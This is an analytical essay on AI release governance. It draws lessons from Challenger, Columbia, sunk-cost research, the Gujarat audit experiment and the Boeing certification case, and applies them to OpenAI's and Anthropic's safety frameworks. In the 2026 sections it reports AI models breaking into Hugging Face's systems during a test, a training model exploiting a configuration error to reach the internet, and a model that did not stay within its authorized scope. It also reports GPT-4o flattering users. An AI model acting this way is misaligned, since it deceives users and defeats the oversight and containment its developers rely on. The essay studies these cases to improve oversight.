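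The launch constraint was recorded against the nozzle joint, but the failure of a joint between booster segments destroyed Challenger. According to one Marshall document, the constraint covered all O-ring problems, although the separate record for the segment joints lists no constraint. Enforcing it would have grounded the shuttle either way, though engineers might then have fixed only the nozzle joint.

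To waive the constraint, Mulloy only had to review the latest data and satisfy himself that flying was acceptable. He did not need a signature from his superiors, who apparently did not know that the constraint existed, although NASA's procedures required Marshall to report it. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo requesting closure while his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error, but as a result Challenger flew without even a written waiver.

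NASA had waived a more basic rule, that the shuttle's critical systems should survive the failure of any one part. Marshall had conceded in December 1982 that the second O-ring could not always back up the first. Headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two officials told investigators that it was approved so the flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection.

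A rule that is easy to override gives little more protection than discretion does. If each waiver had needed a signature from outside the booster project, waivers would have been harder to get, and a senior official would have heard about the O-rings six times in six months.

### Drift or gamble

Managers were under pressure to stay on schedule, and the simplest explanation of the launch is that they knew it was dangerous and gambled. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. It had also promised launch dates to paying customers. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which investigated separately, thought Congress and the administration had helped create this pressure. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate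 a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA and Thiokol had gone through a normalization of deviance, in which a group explains each departure from expectations, survives it, and then treats it as normal, so the next departure has to be larger to cause alarm.

The history of the O-rings fits her account well. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one. By 1984, engineers had calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches and had found that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. They therefore accepted some burning, with a margin of about 5 percent. The nozzle ring from April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Managers blamed the leak check, raised its pressure and kept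 flying. Each of these decisions had a technical reason, and nobody ever had to decide to fly with badly burned seals.

Feynman called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard. Safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed, because even if the chance of disaster was one in 25 per flight, the shuttle had a better than one-in-three chance of completing 24 flights safely. But a Russian roulette player knows that the gun is loaded, whereas the Commission found that neither the Marshall project managers nor Thiokol's management seemed to believe that the risk was critical. Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice is also hard to reconcile with a knowing gamble.

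Not everyone had come to accept the risk. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying without fear of failure, and warned that people could die. Another engineer, Robert Ebeling, thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted that he had not told the right people. Warnings also lost detail as they moved up the organization. An 18-page briefing in February 1985 discussed temperature, but the one-page version for headquarters left temperature out. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that Vaughan calls such failures of communication between layers of management "structural secrecy".

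Drift seems the better explanation for the years before the launch, but it explains the night before less well. By 1986 the accepted reason for flying with damaged O-rings was that the damage was within past experience. A launch at 31°F was outside that experience, so by approving it the managers set aside even their relaxed standard. Pressure from a customer is a plausible reason.

The two explanations call for different kinds of commitment. If managers gamble knowingly, a company can deter them with penalties for breaking the rules and a public record of who approved what. Penalties do much less to prevent drift, because people who have drifted believe they are following the rules. To prevent drift, someone outside the group has to keep the original standard and approve any change to it. If an independent office had held NASA to "no gas touches the O-rings", the argument about redesigning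 the joint would have started in 1981. That standard might have proved stricter than necessary, as the Delaney Clause did, but the booster project would have had to persuade the office to relax it.

### Columbia, seventeen years later

NASA lost a second shuttle on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up during reentry. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure" caused by an "artificial requirement" to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* also describe managers who increasingly accepted substandard performance from parts because earlier flights had succeeded.

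*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there had been any pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. An AI company's executives may likewise be sincere when they say that a launch date did not affect a safety decision, so an outsider should also ask the people who ran the tests.

Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Columbia board's report that compares the accident with Challenger, so the report is weaker support for her account than it first appears. The board also found that shuttle managers and engineers had deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety", which is a reason not to respond simply by adding rules.

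### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). Its routine evaluations had looked good, and people who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the favorable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

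Like Boisjoly, the testers had noticed a real problem that they could not quantify. The available metrics were poorly suited to detecting it because people often like flattery. But OpenAI does not blame the schedule, and it could undo this release within days, so the case is evidence of how companies treat unmeasured concerns, not of launch pressure.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and other metrics look good. This moves the burden of proof back towards those who want to launch. OpenAI also planned tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users. The promise would be stronger if it said who may dismiss a tester's concern. If the manager responsible for the launch can dismiss it alone, the promise may work no better than Mulloy's constraint. OpenAI could require somebody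 outside the product team to answer the concern in writing before release.

The evidence that schedules have shortened OpenAI's safety testing comes mainly from press reports with unnamed sources. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had compressed the tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers now got days instead of the months they had once had. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automation had made its tests faster. Automation may have sped up routine tests, but one tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

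### Can pressure improve a decision?

Some schedule pressure is useful, because engineers can always ask for another test and a deadline forces them to decide which doubts matter. NASA flew more than a hundred shuttle missions, many of them on tight schedules. Investigators study the two that ended in disaster, but nobody counts the launches that went well after a manager overruled a needless objection. The Rogers Commission thought that NASA might have coped with the pressure if it had kept the thorough procedures of the Apollo program. NASA had not kept them, and nobody invited a safety representative to the call on 27 January.

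Pressure also tires people. On 6 January 1986, a crew preparing another shuttle let the shuttle's liquid oxygen run low less than five minutes before the planned liftoff. Investigators cited fatigue and shift work as major causes, and some staff at the launch site were working 72 hours a week.

NASA might have done better with more pressure on the repair. It asked Thiokol for a formal review of the joints in April 1984 and got the final response 16 months later. In October 1985, Ebeling opened a report on the repair team's delays with the word "HELP!" As long as Mulloy waived the constraint, the repair could be late without delaying a flight. If the constraint had grounded the shuttle, everyone who cared about the schedule would have wanted the O-rings fixed. Anthropic's promise to pause seems to have created similar pressure to develop its filters against dangerous biological content, at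 least while the goal looked achievable.

Mulloy's complaint about a new rule on the eve of launch was also partly fair, because a limit that engineers propose the night before is hard to check and easy to mistake for nerves. But Thiokol and NASA could have agreed on a minimum temperature the previous summer, when setting one would not have canceled a launch the next morning. In a laboratory test that Thiokol reported in June 1985, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. An AI developer that gets a worrying test result should likewise decide, while the next release is still months away, what it would take to stop a release.

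## OpenAI's Astra models and the pull of money already spent

Thiokol's engineers objected the night before a launch, when the shuttle was already on the pad. An AI developer is in a similar position if it tests a model thoroughly only after training it. By then the company has spent the training money and can't recover it by holding the model back. Economists call such money a sunk cost and advise people to ignore it. A company that follows this advice perfectly can still release a model it should never have built.

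### Why sunk costs matter to a rational company

Suppose a model costs 6 to train, and releasing it would be worth 10 but cause an expected harm of 5. The company cares about this harm as much as anyone. Before training, the project is worth 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, so the company should not start. But if it works out the harm only after training, it has already spent the 6 and cannot recover it. Release is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the company should release the model.

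A model with value *V*, training cost *C* and expected harm *H* is worth training only if *H* < *V* − *C*, but once it exists it is worth releasing if *H* < *V*. In the example, a company should accept an expected harm of no more than 4 if it asks before training and up to 10 if it asks afterwards, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

If a company knew the harm from the start, it would not train the model. The problem arises when it starts training without a good estimate of the harm because it plans to test the model before release.

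That plan can be reasonable. Suppose the model has a three-in-four chance of being harmless and a one-in-four chance of causing harm of 20, so the expected harm is again 5. Only tests on the finished model can show whether it is dangerous. If the company holds the model back whenever it is dangerous, the project is worth ¾ × 10 − 6 = 1.5. If the company would release it anyway, the project is worth −1, as before. So the training is justified only if the company will act on the test results. A company that expects to pay for two-fifths of the harm would release the dangerous model anyway, because doing so would cost it 8 and bring in 10.

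A promise to stop is also easier to keep before the company has spent the money. The table shows what the company gives up by stopping at different times, leaving aside any harm it would have to pay for.

| When the company checks its condition | Already spent | Still to spend | Given up by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Halfway through the spending | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After training | 6 | 0 | 10 |

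If the company would lose reputation worth 8 by breaking the promise, it will stop before training or halfway through, but not once the model is finished. The same promise therefore constrains the company more if the company checks it early.

Under its original framework of December 2023, OpenAI was to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Each doubling takes about as much computing as all the training before it, so roughly half the money is still unspent at the last check before the end. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz liked that the company had separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

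An early check happens before the dangerous model exists, so staff have to forecast its abilities from smaller or half-trained models and may overestimate or underestimate them. A developer could reasonably check twice, setting a cautious limit before training and a better-informed one before release.

### Experiments on sunk costs

People also find it hard to ignore money they have already spent. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organizational psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive with research money to invest. Some gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, learned that it had done badly, and then had another $20 million to divide between the two. On average, they gave about $13 million of it to the division they had chosen. Students who inherited the same failing choice from another manager gave that division about $9.4 million. The company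 had lost the same money in both cases, so the first group seems to have given more because they had made the original choice themselves.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the effect outside the laboratory in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They arranged for randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets to get a discount. People who paid the full $15 went to about four of the first five plays, compared with a little over three for people who paid less. In another experiment, they asked people whether to spend the last $1 million of a research budget on a plane when a competitor already had a better one. About 85 percent said yes if the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, compared with 17 percent if it had spent nothing.

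These results have limits. The plane was also 90 percent complete in the version that most people approved, so they may have wanted to finish it. A division that is doing badly may need more research money. In the theater study, the difference disappeared in the second half of the season. In a similar pricing experiment with water disinfectant in Zambia, published in 2010, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro found no sign that paying more made households use it more.

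Nobody has run such an experiment on a board of directors that has just paid for a frontier model. Directors have accountants and lawyers to correct them, but their careers also depend on the project. The arithmetic in the previous example holds even if they feel no attachment to the money. Staw's result is another reason not to leave the release decision entirely to the people who approved the training.

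### The 2025 framework and its clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the company's original framework that April, has two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. For example, a model would be Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

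OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". The Critical rule therefore puts a condition on training, and the arithmetic supports that kind of condition.

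But the condition takes effect only if somebody tests the model in time. The 2025 framework requires tests before deployment. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model still in development could be dangerous, the framework lets the company choose a suitable time to test it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. In April 2025, OpenAI also had no standard for the Critical level, but wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

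If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release such a system, so the framework gives the company somewhat more room to adjust.

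METR's 2023 wording would have required a developer to tell the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI's clause lets the company override its commitment by claiming that the overall risk is about the same as before, which most executives would find far easier to sign. OpenAI's clause is stricter in another respect, because it depends on a rival's release, which is a public event, whereas METR's condition depended on what a developer believed about the risks from everyone else's scaling.

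The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents companies from undercutting one another endlessly, but it still lets them all lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company. If the rival has no safeguards, nearly any safeguard meets the requirement. If the rival's model already exposes the world to the danger, OpenAI can more easily argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little to it.

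OpenAI may not need the clause to make this marginal-risk argument. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group could find safeguards sufficient partly because rivals had already released something similar, in which case the clause's duty of public admission might never apply.

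OpenAI would also struggle to rigorously verify a rival's safeguards. In its statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, the company complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards.

### The pauses of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped its most capable models from doing research that let them run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. The framework did not clearly require this, because it obliges OpenAI to review its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are failing but doesn't say that work must stop during the review. Stopping the work seems to have been a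 judgment call, and an easy one, since the models had just broken into another company's systems.

The framework had more influence over the next decision, which concerned an unreleased model called Astra. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in the model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

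That reading is fair, because the framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. But it had no rule for treating an uncertain result as crossing the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the assessment was still preliminary and that OpenAI was following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025. In effect, the company relied on its earlier cautious practice where the framework had no rule.

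On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models and gathered evidence about their behavior. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

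Fortune linked the pause to the framework's commitment to stop at the Critical threshold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also presented it as keeping a commitment. However, the pause did not closely match the rule. OpenAI had not yet formally rated Astra as Critical, a rating that would have required it to halt development of that model until it specified adequate safeguards. The pause covered other models too, but it lasted a fixed two weeks and allowed some training to continue.

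It is also hard to tell how much public pressure contributed. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, names the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind the slowdown. Lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a 10 August article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate.

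The hold on the largest run is the best example of a check made before the money was spent. OpenAI lost time but kept the computing power that the run would have used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the other measures caused significant costs and delays to research, and that new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

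The monitoring came with a useful rule for when to pause. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Doubt therefore counts as a reason to stop, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it counted as a reason to go ahead. Each pause also causes little disruption, so staff have less reason to explain the alert away.

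### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought most of the document dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may well be true, but OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before a model became Critical, and now it had a nearly finished model that might already be Critical.

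On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the company's first model at that level. Within days OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with limited access to the model's cybersecurity abilities. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*, the company believed its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release under the framework.

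The framework allowed the release if OpenAI reached that conclusion, but the conclusion was a judgment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by early December 2026, and its *Safety* newsroom listed none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May, explains how the company's practices fit California and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place. Outsiders therefore seem to have no specific standard for Critical safeguards, written before Astra, against which to check the company's decision.

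OpenAI may have released Astra because it had already paid for it, or because it honestly found that the safeguards worked. The timing fits both explanations. The restrictions also changed the calculation. In the earlier example, suppose that removing some functions reduces the model's value from 10 to 9 and its expected harm from 5 to 1. Release is then worth 8 instead of 5, and the project would have been worth starting, since 9 − 6 − 1 = 2. A company with a finished model has a strong reason to look for restrictions like these, which is good as long as they hold, but it also has a strong reason to believe that they will.

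### The September stop and the model held back

By 11 September OpenAI was considering a slowdown with its competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman suggested a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Getting other labs to agree looked difficult, and when another incident occurred, OpenAI did not wait for them.

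On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Associated Press reported at the time that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The stop lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

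The framework supports this stop better than the one in August. OpenAI had now rated a model as Critical, so it needed adequate safeguards during development, and a model had just got past them. But no clause required the company to stop all such work or specified when it could start again. Only OpenAI could decide whether it was "confident", and it did so within a fortnight. Public pressure was also high, so it is impossible to say whether the company would have stopped as much in a quieter month.

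OpenAI also held back a finished or nearly finished model. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI discussed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. OpenAI's framework requires a safeguards report on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) for any High or Critical model, so the company had to examine this problem, but it used judgment to decide that the results were not good enough.

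OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against the idea that sunk costs control its decisions, because it had presumably already spent most of what the model cost. But it probably lost less than it would have by withholding GPT-6 Astra, because customers could go on using the older model. OpenAI also published safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and by November it was offering GPT-6.1 Sol, from a less capable line than Astra. If these cheaper models captured, say, 7 of the 10 that the withheld model was worth, releasing it would have added only 3, less than the expected harm of 5.

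The version number also suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra reused the base model of GPT-6 Astra, the expensive product of the first stage of training. If so, OpenAI could train the same base further and release a better-behaved version later. A rational company ignores the money already spent on the base, but it cares whether withholding a model loses the revenue or only delays it. Executives may also find it easier to hold back a version than to write off a whole project, given what Staw found about people who have to admit their own failures.

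A shortage of computing power may also have made the pause easier. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If the company could move computers from training to serving customers, it would have lost less than usual by pausing training. OpenAI still says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and there is no reason to doubt that it lost some time to its rivals.

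### Safety evidence before training continues

On 18 November, OpenAI described moving more of its checks earlier by requiring safety cases during training and a safety review before each stage of a model's development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants such arguments, with stronger evidence that a model is behaving as intended, before it has finished paying for the model. According to IT之家, the company accepts that this will slow its releases.

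This is a clear improvement on September, when OpenAI had promised only to wait until it was confident. A written argument gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, and an author who has to produce one before the next stage can't treat the finished model as reason enough to proceed. The procedure would bind OpenAI more if the company also said what happens when reviewers reject a case, and put the procedure into the framework it had promised to rewrite.

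On 30 November OpenAI proposed similar conditions for the whole industry. Developers should show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The conditions for passing the first should concern whether developers can reliably monitor their models. The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), he wanted developers to agree in advance on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold would require. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

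OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th piece of a text that is *N* pieces long, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower is better. Perplexity is useful for a rule about training because developers can forecast it fairly well from the computing power and data they plan to use. They could know that a run would probably cross a threshold before spending anything on it.

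A limit based on perplexity also has practical weaknesses. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If GPT-6.1 Astra reused an older base model, most of its new abilities came from later training, and such a limit might not have reflected them.

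## Giving the decision to someone else: auditors in Gujarat and evaluators inside AI companies

The usefulness of a safety case depends on who judges it, and executives who have already approved the spending are under pressure to accept it. A company could keep the flexibility of judgment but give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the release.

A neutral judge would weigh benefits and harms as the public would. A deliberately cautious judge would give extra weight to harm, much as Rogoff's banker gives extra weight to inflation. An adviser gives an opinion on the same evidence, but the company may ignore that opinion. Thiokol's engineers were advisers in this sense.

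Caution is most useful when the company supplies the evidence. In the release example, suppose the company's reports make every model appear to deserve a release *s* units more permissive than it does. A neutral judge who believes the reports has an expected loss of *s*² + *v*, where *v* is the variance of her own errors. A cautious judge who always subtracts one unit from her estimate has an expected loss of (*s* − 1)² + *v*. She cancels the bias exactly if *s* is 1, but is one unit too strict on average if the reports are unbiased. Her expected loss is lower than the neutral judge's whenever *s* is above one half.

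### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on independent judges comes from audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original scheme, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

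The scheme's written rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates over a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its reviews of them were mostly a formality.

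In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

For two years, the plants in the new scheme had to use auditors whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

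Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new scheme were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely, a fall of 80 percent. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported more truthfully in the new scheme, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

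Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old scheme, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

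The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, and they explain why single changes might fail. Randomly assigned auditors can't afford to take proper measurements if the fee is too low. If the fee is high but nobody rechecks their work, they can collect it and take a bribe as well. Even with rechecks, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business if plants choose them. A company that adopts only the most convenient of these changes therefore can't expect the same result.

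The auditors in Gujarat also had no power to close a plant; they measured pollution, and the regulator decided on penalties. The experiment is therefore evidence for having somebody independent do the measuring when an authority is ready to act on the results. Without the regulator, more honest reports might not have made the air any cleaner.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid its employees who did this work. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

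The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. A House committee found that several employees who represented the FAA at Boeing had known about a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and judged the result catastrophic. None of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, about two in five respondents in such roles said they had perceived undue pressure.

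Delegation can work. Flying became much safer over decades when manufacturers' employees did a lot of the checking, and those employees often understand a design better than anyone at the FAA. But Boeing's arrangement had the main weaknesses of the old scheme in Gujarat, because the company chose and paid its inspectors and the FAA rechecked too little of their work. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which employees could do this work, though Boeing still pays them.

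### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. The officer, a member of staff, also implements and interprets the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the Risk Report after the decision. They must approve the decision when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in it, but the executives who prepare the case have a lot of influence over whether it relies on that argument.

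The Trust is the most independent of these. Anthropic designed it so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would elect a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report under Anthropic's policy, and the company needs the Trust's approval to appoint the reviewers.

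The trustees cannot use any of these powers to veto an ordinary release. They could elect directors willing to replace the chief executive, but that would be a slow and drastic way to stop one launch. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, has more power. The board created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company made it an independent oversight committee that could delay a release. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release.

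On paper, then, OpenAI has a body that is under less pressure to launch than its executives and can overrule them. But outsiders can't tell how readily it uses that power. In November 2025 the body's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell a reporter whether it had ever halted a release. The directors also depend largely on OpenAI's staff for their evidence, so they may need to be more cautious than the reports they receive would warrant.

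### METR's researchers at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

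METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

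A separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR's summary of evidence they can't see.

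METR also has no power to stop a release. If it reports in time, it can make the release embarrassing, which further discourages an override. METR published its review of the August Risk Report's section on automated research on 5 November, 16 weeks after the mid-July date of the models it discussed. Evaluators who can't stop a release should at least be able to publish their opinion beforehand.

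### Who selects, who pays and who checks

| Judge | Who selects | Who pays | Who rechecks the work | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old scheme | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | None |
| Gujarat auditors, new scheme | Random draw | Central pool | Engineering colleges | None, but the regulator can act |
| Boeing's FAA representatives | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, in part | Can withhold approval |
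| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Outside reviewers, in some cases | Full |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee for the acceleration project | No second team with equal access | None |

METR does best on pay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary, reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration project, though it accepted free use of the models, mostly for data analysis. That is a small inducement compared with a fee. But METR also needs access to do its work, so it could still feel pressure to keep Anthropic happy.

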